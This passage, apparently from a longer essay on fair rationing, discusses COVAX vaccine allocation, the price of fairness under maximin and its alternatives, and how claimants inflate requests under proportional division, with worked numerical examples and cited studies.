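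The first of the model's three phases aims to prevent early deaths and other irreversible harm. It uses standard expected years of life lost, which, as Scientific American's *How to Decide Who Should Get a COVID-19 Vaccine First* explains, compares the age at death with global life expectancy. The global figure matters for poor countries. If the reference age is 80, a death at 50 counts as 30 lost years everywhere, whereas national figures would count only about 10 in a country where people typically live to 60. The second phase also considers economic and social harm, and the third favours countries with high transmission.

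The Fair Priority Model sends early doses wherever they prevent the most loss, so some countries might get none at first. A maximin rule that measured need by years of life at risk would instead give every country doses for the same fraction of its need. In the example, if the virus is spreading in the younger country and the older one has nearly stopped it, the model puts the younger country first despite its smaller priority groups.

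Emanuel was right that population is a poor measure of need. Two people of the same age can face very different risks if only one lives where the virus is spreading. But allocating by need required information that governments didn't have. India was recording under 15,000 cases a day for most of February 2021 and more than 400,000 on some days in early May, so a plan based on the February figures would have ranked it far too low. Death records were also unreliable. WHO later estimated that India had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten times the official COVID toll, although the Indian government rejected the estimate. A country that undercounts its deaths seems to need less than it does, as Sen's widows did. Population figures are older and cruder, but nearly 200 governments could check them.

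If supply remained very short after the first phase, WHO planned to weight allocations by the threat each country faced from the virus and how vulnerable it was. The weights would affect how soon each country's doses arrived, but WHO still intended every country to receive all the doses it had requested.

COVAX therefore adopted the population rule, but the doses people received didn't match it, because rich countries had also signed their own contracts with manufacturers. Those contracts didn't reduce their share of COVAX doses in the first phase. The distribution forecast that COVAX published in February 2021 included about 1.9 million doses for Canada, which had already ordered enough elsewhere to vaccinate its population several times over. This corresponds to the row in the two-clinic table that leaves out the 60 doses in the refrigerator.

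COVAX also planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't reach its first billion until January 2022. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* reports that the independent group that checked allocations had approved only 730 million doses by the time people around the world had received about 8 billion. Donors earmarked many of the doses they gave through COVAX for particular countries, so the allocation formula didn't apply to those doses either.

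By then COVAX had changed its measure. WHO reports that, where feasible, COVAX's limited supply had recently gone to countries with low total coverage that probably had no other source of vaccine. This is close to maximising the lowest total coverage, counting doses from every source. If COVAX had done this from the start, Canada would have received nothing until the poorest countries caught up, but governments with their own contracts would have had less reason to join and help pay for the scheme. Even then, the formula would have applied to less than a tenth of the world's doses.

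## What is lost when everyone gets the same fraction?

Even with the right denominator, giving everyone the same fraction may do less good than some other division. Operations researchers call the loss from choosing the fair allocation the price of fairness, and they measure it as a share of the greatest possible total benefit. If the best plan would cure 100 people and the fair one would cure 80, the price of fairness is 20 percent.

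Nothing is lost in the simplest case, where each dose treats one patient, does every patient the same amount of good, and costs the same to deliver anywhere. The three clinics that want 20, 60 and 120 doses will then treat 100 patients between them however the official divides the 100 doses, as long as no clinic gets more than it can use. Equal fractions can waste doses only if one of these conditions fails, which often happens in practice.

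### Goods that work only in full

Suppose 20 patients each need a course of 10 tablets to cure an infection, and there are 100 tablets. Giving each patient 5 tablets may cure nobody, while giving ten patients full courses cures ten. The minimum fill rate is one half under the first plan and zero under the second, so maximin selects the first. If half a course cures nobody, the price of fairness is 100 percent, because all ten possible cures are lost.

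This happens because the rationer treats half a course as half a cure, not because of maximin itself. If the rationer measured a patient's position by whether they recover, the worst position would be the same under both plans, because somebody stays ill either way. Leximin would then choose the plan that cures ten patients.

The size of the loss also depends on who counts as a claimant. If the 20 patients are split evenly between two clinics, equal fractions give each clinic 50 tablets, enough for five full courses. If the clinics give out only full courses, ten patients recover and nothing is lost. With four clinics of five patients, each clinic gets 25 tablets, which is two courses with 5 tablets left over, so eight patients recover and 20 tablets are wasted. The official can avoid this waste by allocating whole courses, which turns the problem into the one about ventilators. When the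 claimants are individual patients, whole courses leave half of them with nothing, and the official might choose the recipients by lottery.

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) illustrates the loss with two people. A planner can give everything to either person, who gains a benefit of 1, or split it, which gives each a tiny benefit $\varepsilon$. The split has the higher minimum but loses a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of the possible total benefit, or 98 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A coin toss for the whole amount would give each person an expected benefit of one half without reducing the total.

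### Goods whose first units do most

In 2016 a yellow fever outbreak threatened Kinshasa while the world's vaccine reserve was running low. Health workers there gave more than seven million people a fifth of the standard dose. In a later study, 98 percent of the participants who had no antibodies beforehand had them a month after the injection. With 100 standard doses and 500 people waiting, a fifth of a dose each would therefore protect about 490 people, while full doses would protect about 100.

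Equal fractions do well here because the first part of the dose does most of the work. To see how general this is, write $g(f)$ for the benefit to a person who gets a fraction $f$ of what they need, and suppose that $g$ rises more and more slowly. Let claimant $i$ be a clinic with $d_i$ patients who each need one unit, and let the clinic share out its supply evenly. Then for any division of the supply $s$ among clinics with a total demand of $D$,

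$$\sum_i d_i\, g\!\left(\frac{x_i}{d_i}\right) \;\le\; D\, g\!\left(\frac{s}{D}\right).$$

Equal fractions attain the upper bound on the right-hand side. Moving a unit from a patient with a high fill rate to one with a low fill rate always increases the total benefit, so the fairest division also does the most good.

Giving everyone the same fraction can reduce the total benefit when the claimants are single people with different needs. Suppose two patients need 10 and 40 units, only 25 are available, and each patient's benefit is the square root of their fill rate. Equal fractions meet half of each patient's need, for a total benefit of 1.41. Meeting the smaller need in full and giving the other patient the remaining 15 units raises the total to 1.61. Equal fractions therefore lose 12 percent of the achievable benefit, a loss known as the price of fairness. The loss arises because a unit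 covers a tenth of the first patient's need but only a fortieth of the second's, so at equal fill rates it does more good for the first.

Even a yellow fever vaccine must stop working below some fraction of a dose, and below that point it is like the tablets. Equal fractions can therefore be the best division or the worst, depending on how well a partial dose works, which the fill rate doesn't measure.

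### Waiting

RAND's complaint that the fill rate ignores waiting matters again when relief arrives over several days. Suppose two villages each need a truckload of water a day for six days, but only one truckload arrives each day. If the trucks alternate between the villages, each village is dry every other day. If one village gets the first three loads and the other gets the last three, each has three dry days in a row. Both plans give each village a fill rate of one half, but people who can survive one day without water may not survive three.

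José Holguín-Veras, an American transport engineer, and his colleagues proposed in 2013 that relief planners should count this harm directly, as a deprivation cost. They defined it as the economic value of the suffering caused by lacking a good, and argued that planners should minimise it together with transport costs. The deprivation cost rises faster and faster as the wait gets longer. If the cost of a dry spell is the square of its length in days, alternating the trucks costs each village 3, for three one-day spells, while the other plan costs each village 9.

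Because the cost rises faster the longer people go without water, a planner who minimises the total will tend to send the next truck to whoever has waited longest. This protects people who are badly off without giving them absolute priority. However, it is difficult to put a price on suffering. One method is to ask people what they would pay for water after a given number of hours without it, but richer people can offer more, so a planner who used the unadjusted answers would send water to them sooner.

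### A food pantry that insists on equality

Equal fill rates can cause delay. Orgut and Reusken (2026), in *Scheduling and Allocation of Uncertain, Scarce, Equitable, and Perishable Supply in Humanitarian Contexts*, study a pantry that schedules each household for one visit on a set day before it knows how much food donors will send. Once it learns the week's donations, it decides how much to give each household. In a three-day example, four households need 50, 80, 80 and 70 pounds, and donors deliver 40, 90 and 50 pounds on successive days.

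| Schedule | Fill rates | Pounds left over | Average days in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 1 | 14% each | 140 | 0 |
| Everyone on day 3 | 64% each | 0 | 0.94 |
| First two on day 1, other two on day 3 | 31%, 31%, 93%, 93% | 0 | 0.50 |

Each schedule does badly on at least one measure, but a better one exists. If the household that needs 50 comes on day 1, the one that needs 70 and one that needs 80 come on day 2, and the last household comes on day 3, everyone gets 64 percent, nothing is left over, and the food waits 0.05 days on average. When donations are known in advance, giving everyone the same fraction sacrifices almost nothing in this example.

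The cost appears when the pantry fixes the schedule and the donations turn out differently. Orgut and Reusken show that under strict equality the common fill rate is

$$R = \min_t \frac{\text{supply received up to day } t}{\text{demand scheduled up to day } t}.$$

One bad day early in the week can therefore lower everyone's fraction. Suppose the pantry uses the good schedule, but the donations are 20, 110 and 50 pounds, which still total 180. On day 1 there are 20 pounds for a household that needs 50, so no household that week can get more than 40 percent of what it needs.

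| Rule | Day 1 household | Other households | Pounds distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill rates must be equal | 40% | 40% | 112 |
| Fill rates may differ by 10 points | 40% | 50% | 135 |
| Leximin | 40% | 70% | 180 |

The lowest fill rate is 40 percent in every row. Strict equality leaves 68 pounds undistributed without helping the worst-served household. Maximin doesn't require this, and leximin forbids it, so the loss the study measures comes from limiting the gap between households, not from maximin.

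Orgut and Reusken simulated a pantry with five collection days, using American data on household sizes and food insecurity. Their score counts a pound handed out on the first day five times and a pound on the last day once. In the runs with 20 households, letting fill rates differ by 10 points raised the score by between 1.8 and 2.9 percent, depending on how donations were spread over the week. Letting them differ by more than 25 points brought no meaningful further gain. They call the improvement from modestly relaxing equal fill rates substantial. That seems generous for 2 or 3 percent, although they point out that even 1 percent of the food at one Chicago pantry is about 40 meals a week.

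Their figures suggest another way to get the same gain. A pantry that knew its donations before making the schedule could keep strict equality and score almost exactly as well as one that allowed a 10-point gap without knowing them. A manager who cares about equality might do better to press donors for earlier commitments than to allow a gap.

### When some people cost more to reach

Unequal costs cause larger losses. Suppose a relief agency has a budget of 100 and two villages need 50 units of food each. Delivery costs 1 per unit to the near village and 9 per unit to the distant one. Equal fractions give each village 10 units, a fill rate of 20 percent, at a cost of 10 for the near village and 90 for the distant one. The plan that delivers the most food spends 50 to meet the near village's full need and the other 50 to send 5.6 units to the distant one. It delivers 55.6 units in total, compared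 with 20 under equal fractions, so the price of fairness is 64 percent.

Giving the distant village an extra 4.4 units leaves the near village with 40 fewer. With other delivery costs, the loss can be zero or nearly total.

| Cost per unit, distant village | Equal fill rate | Units delivered, equal fractions | Units delivered, cheapest plan | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
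| 3 | 50% | 50 | 66.7 | 25% |
| 9 | 20% | 20 | 55.6 | 64% |
| 99 | 2% | 2 | 50.5 | 96% |

The table assumes that a unit does the same good in both villages. If the distant village is hungrier, its 4.4 units could do much more good than 4.4 units in the near village, though probably not nine times as much.

### How large can the loss get?

Bertsimas and colleagues looked for a general limit. They assume that the possible results form a convex set, which means that if two allocations are possible, so is any average of them. They also assume that every claimant could reach the same best result if the planner served nobody else. With $n$ claimants, the price of max-min fairness is then at most

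$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

For two claimants that is 11.1 percent, and for ten it is 66.9 percent.

The proof is short enough to follow. Set each claimant's best result to 1, and let $\phi$ be the highest minimum that the planner can guarantee to everyone. The fair allocation is then worth at least $n\phi$. Because the set is convex, there are weights for the claimants, adding up to 1, under which no possible allocation has a weighted total above $\phi$. No weight can exceed $\phi$ either, since each claimant could have reached 1 alone. Any allocation therefore falls short of giving everyone 1 by a weighted total of at least $1-\phi$, and with no weight above $\phi$ the unweighted shortfall is at least $(1-\phi)/\phi$. The best total is at most $n + 1 - 1/\phi$, and so

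$$\frac{\text{fair total}}{\text{best total}} \;\ge\; \frac{n\phi}{\,n+1-1/\phi\,} \;\ge\; \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The last step comes from choosing the value of $\phi$ that makes the middle fraction smallest, which is $2/(n+1)$.

Bertsimas and colleagues also give examples that reach the limit, which can be restated in terms of villages. In both examples below, the budget is again 100 and every village needs 100 units. With two villages at costs of 0.50 and 1 per unit, serving the cheaper village first delivers 150 units, while equal fractions deliver 133.3, a loss of 11.1 percent. With ten villages, five at 0.10 and five at 1, serving the cheaper villages first delivers 550 units. Equal fractions give every village 18.2 units, or 182 in total, a loss of 66.9 percent.

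The earlier pair of villages lost 64 percent, far above the limit for two claimants, because it breaks the assumption about equal best results. The whole budget could buy the near village all 50 units it needs, but it could buy the distant one only 11.1. In such cases the rule that Bertsimas and colleagues study doesn't divide by need. It gives each claimant the same fraction of what they could have had alone, which here means 33.3 and 7.4 units, two thirds of the best result for each village. The loss falls to 27 percent. For unequal best results, their limit becomes

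$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{\text{average best result}}{\text{largest best result}},$$

or 46 percent for these two villages. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers this limit for many cases and finds that the loss can be largest when one claimant could gain a great deal and all the others could gain very little.

Measuring each person's share against what they could have had alone reduces the loss from fairness, partly because it sets a lower target for people who are hard to reach. The distant village gets 15 percent of its need, while the near one gets 67 percent. A planner who thinks villagers shouldn't suffer for living at the end of a bad road will want to measure shares against need and accept the greater loss.

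The limits on the loss are also lower for a rule that maximises the product of the claimants' benefits. Engineers call this proportional fairness, but it is different from the proportional rule. Bertsimas and colleagues put the most it can lose at 8.6 percent for two claimants, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* reduces this to 6.7 percent. With ten villages, the product rule spends 10 on each. The five near villages get all 100 units they need and the five distant ones get 10 each, so the total is 550 and nothing is lost from it. The agency's choice is between 18 percent for everyone and 100 percent for half the villages with 10 percent for the rest. It is hard to see how people in the distant villages could insist on 8 extra units when each one takes 10 from the near villages, unless 10 units are too few to live on.

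These figures are worst cases, and many real problems come nowhere near them. The comparison with the most efficient plan can also mislead, because that plan may never be adopted. Bertsimas and colleagues mention American air traffic control, where flight delays cost the airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published many schedules that would have cut the total, but few were used, ostensibly because some airlines would have been worse off. If the losers can block the efficient plan, the real loss from choosing the fair one is smaller than the formula gives.

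### Arrow's objection

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, made the best-known complaint about the losses maximin allows. Under maximin, any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, as long as the loser doesn't become the worst off. Arrow imagined medical procedures that "keep people barely alive but with little satisfaction" and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin would seem to require society to pay for them.

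For a fixed stock of one good that costs the same to deliver everywhere, the minimum fill rate doesn't have this problem. It never gives anyone more than the fraction $s/D$ of their demand, and it takes no account of how ill they are, as Harsanyi's antibiotic case showed. The rule can still waste medicine on someone who won't benefit, but it can't give that person the whole stock.

The problem returns when costs differ. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 to spend on two patients. One needs a treatment that costs 1,000 and would cure them, and the other needs a treatment that costs 99,000 and would add a few weeks of life. If both treatments can be given in part, equal fractions give each patient a tenth of what they need, so the hospital spends 100 on the patient it could have cured and 9,900 on the other. This is Arrow's example on a smaller scale. The fill rate allows it because it depends only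 on the fraction of the treatment each patient receives. The only limit is that a claimant stops drawing on the budget once their demand is met.

Unequal costs also mean that the near village does far better when the distant village is impossible to help than when it is very expensive to help. When the distant village costs 99 per unit, the near village gets 1 unit. If a landslide then closes the road for good, the distant village's fill rate is zero whatever the agency does, and leximin gives the near village all 50 units it needs. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, find a related problem in the rule that gives everyone the same fraction of their best result. If one party can gain only when nobody else does, that rule leaves everybody with nothing.

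Rawls replied to such objections, including the case of the billion dollars and the penny, that these trade-offs wouldn't come up in a just society, because gains for the better-off would keep improving the position of the worst-off. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and high earners' income tax at the same time. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, people would still differ in what they inherit and in their luck. Arrow added that if Rawls were right, everyone's satisfaction would rise together, and maximin would recommend the same policies as maximising the total.

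### Weights, floors and a chosen gap

An obvious compromise is to give the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority. Derek Parfit made the case for this in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On the view he described, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit distinguished this from valuing equality in itself, which would imply that making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains. By that reasoning, the pantry's decision to leave 68 pounds on the shelf was an improvement in one respect, because it kept the shares equal.

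One way to turn priority into a formula is to maximise

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $u_i$ is how well claimant $i$ does, and $\alpha$ sets how much priority the worse-off get. When $\alpha$ is 0 the formula is the plain total, when it is 1 the sum of logarithms takes its place, and as it grows without limit the result approaches maximin. A gain of one unit for claimant $i$ makes up for a loss of $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ units by claimant $j$. With $\alpha$ at 2, somebody who has half as much counts four times as heavily. For the villages with delivery costs of 1 and 9, the results are as follows.

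| Value of $\alpha$ | Near village | Distant village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 9.3 | 25.5 |
| Maximin | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Weights avoid Arrow's worst case because a large enough loss to the better-off always outweighs a small gain to the worst-off. But $\alpha$ is hard to choose because, as Chen and Hooker point out, it has no obvious meaning outside the formula. An official who picks 2 over 4 can't easily explain why to the near village, which loses 9 units as a result. If the measure is a fill rate, the formula also gives priority to the worst-served, who may not be the badly off people Parfit had in mind.

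A guaranteed floor is easier to explain, and people in experiments often choose one. The agency promises every village at least a certain fill rate and then delivers as much as it can. In the example, a floor of 11 percent doesn't reduce the total, because the cheapest plan already gives the distant village that much. Each further percentage point gives the distant village another half unit. That costs 4.5 and takes 4.5 units from the near village, so the total falls by 4. A floor of 15 percent delivers 40 units, and a floor of 20 percent gives the villages equal fractions again. The official can show the public how much each increase in the floor reduces the total and let them debate it.

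A floor works best when there is a reason for its level. Relief agencies commonly aim for at least 15 litres of water per person per day, because people need about that much to drink, cook and wash. There is no such reason for a floor of 15 percent of whatever a village asked for. Floors also fail when there isn't enough to bring everyone up to them. If people need at least 15 litres and the agency has only 10 litres each, it faces the same choice as the doctor with 100 tablets.

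Chen and Hooker propose switching between priority for the worst-off and total benefit at a gap that the official chooses. Claimants whose benefit is within the gap $\Delta$ of the lowest count as disadvantaged and get priority, and beyond the gap the rule simply adds benefits up. For two people, the official maximises

$$2\min(u_1,u_2)+\max\big(\Delta,\ |u_1-u_2|\big).$$

This score equals the total of the two benefits when they differ by more than $\Delta$, and otherwise depends only on the lower one. Setting $\Delta$ to zero therefore gives the greatest total, and a very large $\Delta$ gives maximin. With more people, the rule determines the lowest benefit first, then the second lowest, and so on, as leximin does, until it reaches someone whose benefit is more than $\Delta$ above the lowest.

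$\Delta$ has an advantage over $\alpha$ because it is in the same units as the benefit. People can sensibly discuss whether a patient who expects to live one year longer than the worst-off patient should still count as disadvantaged. But a small change in $\Delta$ can produce a very different allocation. For the two villages, the cheapest plan scores 55.6 and equal division scores $20+\Delta$, so the rule picks the cheapest plan for any $\Delta$ below 35.6 units and equal fractions for any $\Delta$ above that. It never picks anything in between, such as the 25 and 8.3 units that $\alpha = 2$ gives.

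Chen and Hooker tried the rule on a health budget with 33 groups of patients, each of which either gets its treatment or doesn't. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They warn that the costs and medical data are out of date, so the example shows how the rule behaves but isn't advice about medicine.

| Gap in QALYs | Average QALYs per patient | Dialysis groups treated (of 12) | Heart bypass groups treated (of 9) | Pacemaker groups treated (of 3) |
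|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 7.23 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 7.09 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 or more | 5.94 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Dialysis is expensive for the life it adds, so a planner who cares only about total benefit pays for none of it, although dialysis patients are among the worst off without treatment. With a gap of one year, the planner treats ten of the twelve dialysis groups and gives up about 4 percent of the average benefit. Under full leximin, the planner gives up 21 percent, or 16 percent if ties are broken in favour of the greater total. Most of that loss comes in the last step, when the planner stops paying for pacemakers, which are fairly cheap but go to the patients who are best off without treatment.

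Bypass patients could object even to the small gap, since five of their nine groups lose treatment under it. The average also doesn't fall steadily as the gap widens. It is 6.94 with a gap of 5 years and 7.12 with a gap of 6, because funding or dropping one group changes what the planner can afford for the others. Chen and Hooker therefore suggest running the calculation for many gaps and discarding any plan that another beats on both fairness and total benefit, which leaves officials fewer plans to choose from.

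## Can claimants gain by overstating their need?

A planner needs accurate demand figures to weigh fairness against total benefit, but claimants often supply those figures themselves. When everyone gets the same fraction of what they request, a claimant can get more by requesting more. Suppose two shops can each sell 80 units but must share 100. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 and the other still orders 80, they get 66.7 and 33.3.

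### Why orders escalate

A shop that wants exactly 80 of the 100 units needs its order to be four fifths of the total, so its best reply is to order four times as much as its rival, and the rival can do the same calculation.

| Step | Shop A orders | Shop B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they can sell | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| A replies to B | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
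| B replies to A | 320 | 1,280 | 20 | 80 |
| A replies to B | 5,120 | 1,280 | 80 | 20 |

The orders never settle because there is no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of orders that are best replies to each other. If the supplier caps orders at 200, both shops order 200 and each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 units from shops that could sell 160. If the cap is 1,000, both order 1,000.

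When needs differ, exaggeration also changes who gets what. The three clinics need 20, 60 and 120 doses, and there are 100. If the clinic that needs 60 asks for 210 and the others ask for what they need, requests total 350 and the clinics receive 5.7, 60 and 34.3 doses. The official's records show a fill rate of 29 percent for every clinic, which looks fair, but the clinic that exaggerated can treat all its patients while the other two can treat only 29 percent of theirs.

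If all three clinics know each other's needs and can ask for up to 600 doses, the two larger ones ask for 600 each and the smallest asks for 300. The smallest then receives 20 doses and the others receive 40 each, which is the equal-awards division. So a proportional rule with the same cap for everyone can equalise amounts when claimants exploit it, and the official learns almost nothing about their needs.

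### The rationing game

Exaggerating carries no risk in these examples because each shop knows there will be a shortage. If supply turned out to be ample, a shop that inflated its order to 320 units would get all 320. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) included this risk in what they called the rationing game, in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Identical retailers order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce, and if supply falls short, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to orders. Retailers lose money on every sale they miss and on every unit they can't sell. Lee and colleagues proved that retailers in equilibrium still order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

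How much claimants overstate their need depends on the cost of unsold goods. Suppose two shops can each sell 80 units, and supply is equally likely to be 100 units or enough to fill any order. A missed sale costs a shop 8, and an unsold unit costs it 1. In equilibrium, each shop orders 200. Each gets 50 in a shortage and otherwise has 120 left unsold. If an unsold unit cost as much as a missed sale, both would order 80. As the cost of an unsold unit approaches zero, orders grow without limit, which is a problem for a relief agency that gives its supplies away.

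Lee and colleagues studied why orders vary more than sales, which they called the bullwhip effect. One cause is the rationing game, in which retailers exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage. Wholesalers do the same when they fear that the manufacturer will run short, so the distortion grows at each level. Lee and colleagues also identify three other causes, including bulk buying when prices are low. But the rationing game is a particular problem for a rationer, because it makes orders least reliable during a shortage.

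Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, showed that a broad class of allocation rules encourages retailers to order more than they need. Under another class, retailers order exactly what they need, but no such rule also maximises their total profit. This is probably because the most profitable division favours retailers with more customers, and a retailer can exaggerate how many it has. They also found that inflated orders may lead the supplier to build more capacity than honest ones would.

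In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, also from 1999, the same two economists found that the retailers' ordering game may have no equilibrium under the proportional rule or under a rule that cuts every order by the same number of units. Any order above a retailer's real need "can be justified, no matter how large".

In a laboratory experiment, Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, paid volunteers to play two retailers who share a supply under the proportional rule. The players ordered more than they needed, but much less than the equilibrium predicts, and they moved closer to it with practice. The researchers' best explanation was that players make mistakes and are unsure what the other will do. Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity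 Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found that when customer demand is uncertain, the standard theory also overstates how often people order honestly. An official therefore shouldn't expect orders to be accurate or to grow without limit.

### A rule that makes honesty safe

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied people who each want a definite amount and are worse off the further they end up from it, whether above or below. One of his examples was a group of partners who have to share out a fixed amount of work. He proved that only one rule meets three conditions:

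- It is efficient, so in a shortage nobody gets more than they want.
- It is anonymous, so people's names don't affect what they get.
- It is strategy-proof, so nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report.

This is the uniform rule. In a shortage it is the same as the equal-awards rule, under which everyone gets what they ask for up to a common limit.

To see why honesty is safe, take the clinic that needs 60 doses while the others ask for 20 and 120.

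| The clinic asks for | Proportional rule gives it | Uniform rule gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 22.2 | 40 |
| 60 (its need) | 30 | 40 |
| 210 | 60 | 40 |

Under the uniform rule, the other clinics' requests limit this clinic to 40 doses. It can get any amount up to 40 by asking for it, but it cannot raise that limit by asking for more. Since it needs 60, its best outcome is 40, which an honest request gets it. The smallest clinic could get up to 33.3 doses but needs only 20, so it also does best by requesting what it needs.

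A claimant could also try asking for so little that the shortage disappears. If the largest clinic asked for 10 doses instead of 120, requests would total 90. Sprumont's rule always hands out everything, so that clinic would be raised to 20 doses, fewer than the 40 it would have received by asking honestly.

Sprumont showed that all three conditions are necessary by giving, for each one, a rule that fails only that condition. Equal division regardless of requests is inefficient because it can give people more than they want, and serving people in a fixed order isn't anonymous because it favours those at the front. The proportional rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of their request, is efficient and anonymous, so his theorem implies that people can sometimes gain by exaggerating.

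The uniform rule encourages honest requests but makes access to treatment very unequal. The clinics' fill rates are 100, 67 and 33 percent instead of 50 percent each. If each dose treats one patient, a patient at the largest clinic is a third as likely to be treated as one at the smallest.

Claimants may also gain by overstating their need if they can benefit from more than they need. If the smallest clinic could sell or store spare doses, it would ask for at least 33.3. Claimants might also want the excess to keep it from a competitor. Cho and Tang (2014) describe a result in which one of two retailers competing for the same customers may inflate its order even under the uniform rule.

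According to *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026), Hervé Moulin proved in 2017 that no group can misreport under the rule so that some members gain and none loses, even when further limits apply to how the goods can be divided. But claimants can still gain by splitting a request among several names or by passing goods to each other afterwards.

*Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that when the rationer applies the rule to each of several goods separately, it stays strategy-proof but is no longer efficient. Two hospitals that both want more than half the gowns and more than half the masks would each get half of the gowns and half of the masks, even if both would prefer to trade some of one's gowns for some of the other's masks.

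### Whether people notice

People may misreport their needs even when a rule ensures they can't gain by doing so. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, had pairs of volunteers at Texas A&M University divide 20 units under the uniform rule. Each person had an ideal amount, knew their partner's, and earned less the further their share was from their own ideal. When both simply submitted a number, the resulting division matched the one from honest reports 49 percent of the time. In the four set-ups where honest reports would not have led to an equal split, it matched only 21 to 42 percent of the time.

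The advantage of honesty is hard to see. Someone who wants 5 units earns between 15 and 20 points, depending on the partner's request, whether they ask for 5 or for 4. They have to compare the two for each possible request by the partner to see that asking for 5 is never worse and sometimes better. When Brown and colleagues let people watch each other's provisional requests and the resulting amounts before the deadline, the success rate rose to 74 percent. A version in which people moved step by step towards their preferred amount did no better than the plain one, although theorists had expected it to be easier to understand.

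*Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms* (Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz, 2022) compares allocation rules in a study prompted by a large dairy company that allocates stock in proportion to orders. Gürbüz reports that volunteers were much more truthful under the uniform rule, but still ordered their true demand only 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent under the proportional and equal-losses rules. Exaggeration grew over time as people learned that others were doing it, and it reduced their own profits because many misjudged how much to inflate their orders.

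### Keeping equal fractions

An official who wants to keep equal fractions can penalize exaggeration or base the shares on something other than the request. Lee and colleagues describe contracts that take the first approach. A buyer forecasts its order 18 weeks before delivery, may change the forecast by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and then has to take what it ordered. Lee and colleagues say free returns and easy cancellation encourage inflated orders, but restricting returns would be awkward for a medical stockpile, which wants unused ventilators back so that it can send them elsewhere. They also suggest telling buyers how much stock there is, since some exaggerate because they believe in shortages that don't exist.

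They also suggest allocating by past sales, as General Motors did with scarce cars. Cachon and Lariviere examined this system, known as turn-and-earn, in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999). In their model, two dealers in different regions sell cars in a slack period and may face a shortage in the next. The manufacturer reserves a number of cars equal to the difference in their sales for the dealer who sold more, and splits the rest equally. With 100 cars and past sales of 40 and 30, the dealers get 55 and 45. Each extra car a dealer sells in the slack period therefore earns it half a car more in the shortage.

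Both dealers respond by selling more in the slack period than is profitable. Since they do so equally, neither gets a larger share, and both lose money while the manufacturer gains. The combined profit of manufacturer and dealers tends to rise when capacity is moderately tight, because the factory has less idle time, but fall when it is very tight. A clinic whose vaccine allocation depended on past use would have a similar reason to vaccinate low-risk people in a quiet month. Allocating by past use also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Car dealers complained that allocation systems favoured established dealers, and a district that had no clinic last year has no record of past use.

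Shares fixed before the shortage avoid this distortion. Suppose the official announces that three clinics will get 10, 30 and 60 percent of any supply, based on their registered patients, and that any clinic needing less than its share leaves the rest to the others. If there are 100 doses and the clinics need 20, 60 and 120, each gets half of what it needs. If the middle clinic turns out to need only 10 doses, the other two share the remaining 90 and each can treat 64 percent of its patients, compared with 67 percent under equal fractions. No clinic can treat more patients by asking for more than it needs. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues tested a similar rule, which allows unequal amounts without rewarding exaggeration, and found about as much honesty as under the uniform rule.

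But fixed shares don't adjust when an outbreak raises a clinic's need. If the smallest clinic's need doubles to 40, it still gets 10 doses and can treat a quarter of its patients, while equal fractions would have covered 45 percent of need at every clinic. The official could revise the shares, but then the clinics would have a reason to influence the revision.

### Can an official check?

The remaining approach is to verify need and punish false claims. The shop that ordered 160 instead of 80 gained 16.7 units. If auditors check one order in ten, the penalty must be worth more than 167 units to make the lie unprofitable on average, which is over three times what an honest shop receives. Fining a public clinic or cutting its next allocation would hurt its patients, so it may be better to penalise whoever signed the request.

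Claimants can gain by overstating their need if the official divides the remaining stock in proportion to the current request and forecasts of later ones. If the clinic that needs 20 doses comes first and the official expects the other two to request a total of 180, the clinic gets 10 of the 100 doses by requesting 20, but all 20 it needs by requesting 45. The last clinic in line has no reason to exaggerate, because it gets whatever is left, up to its request.

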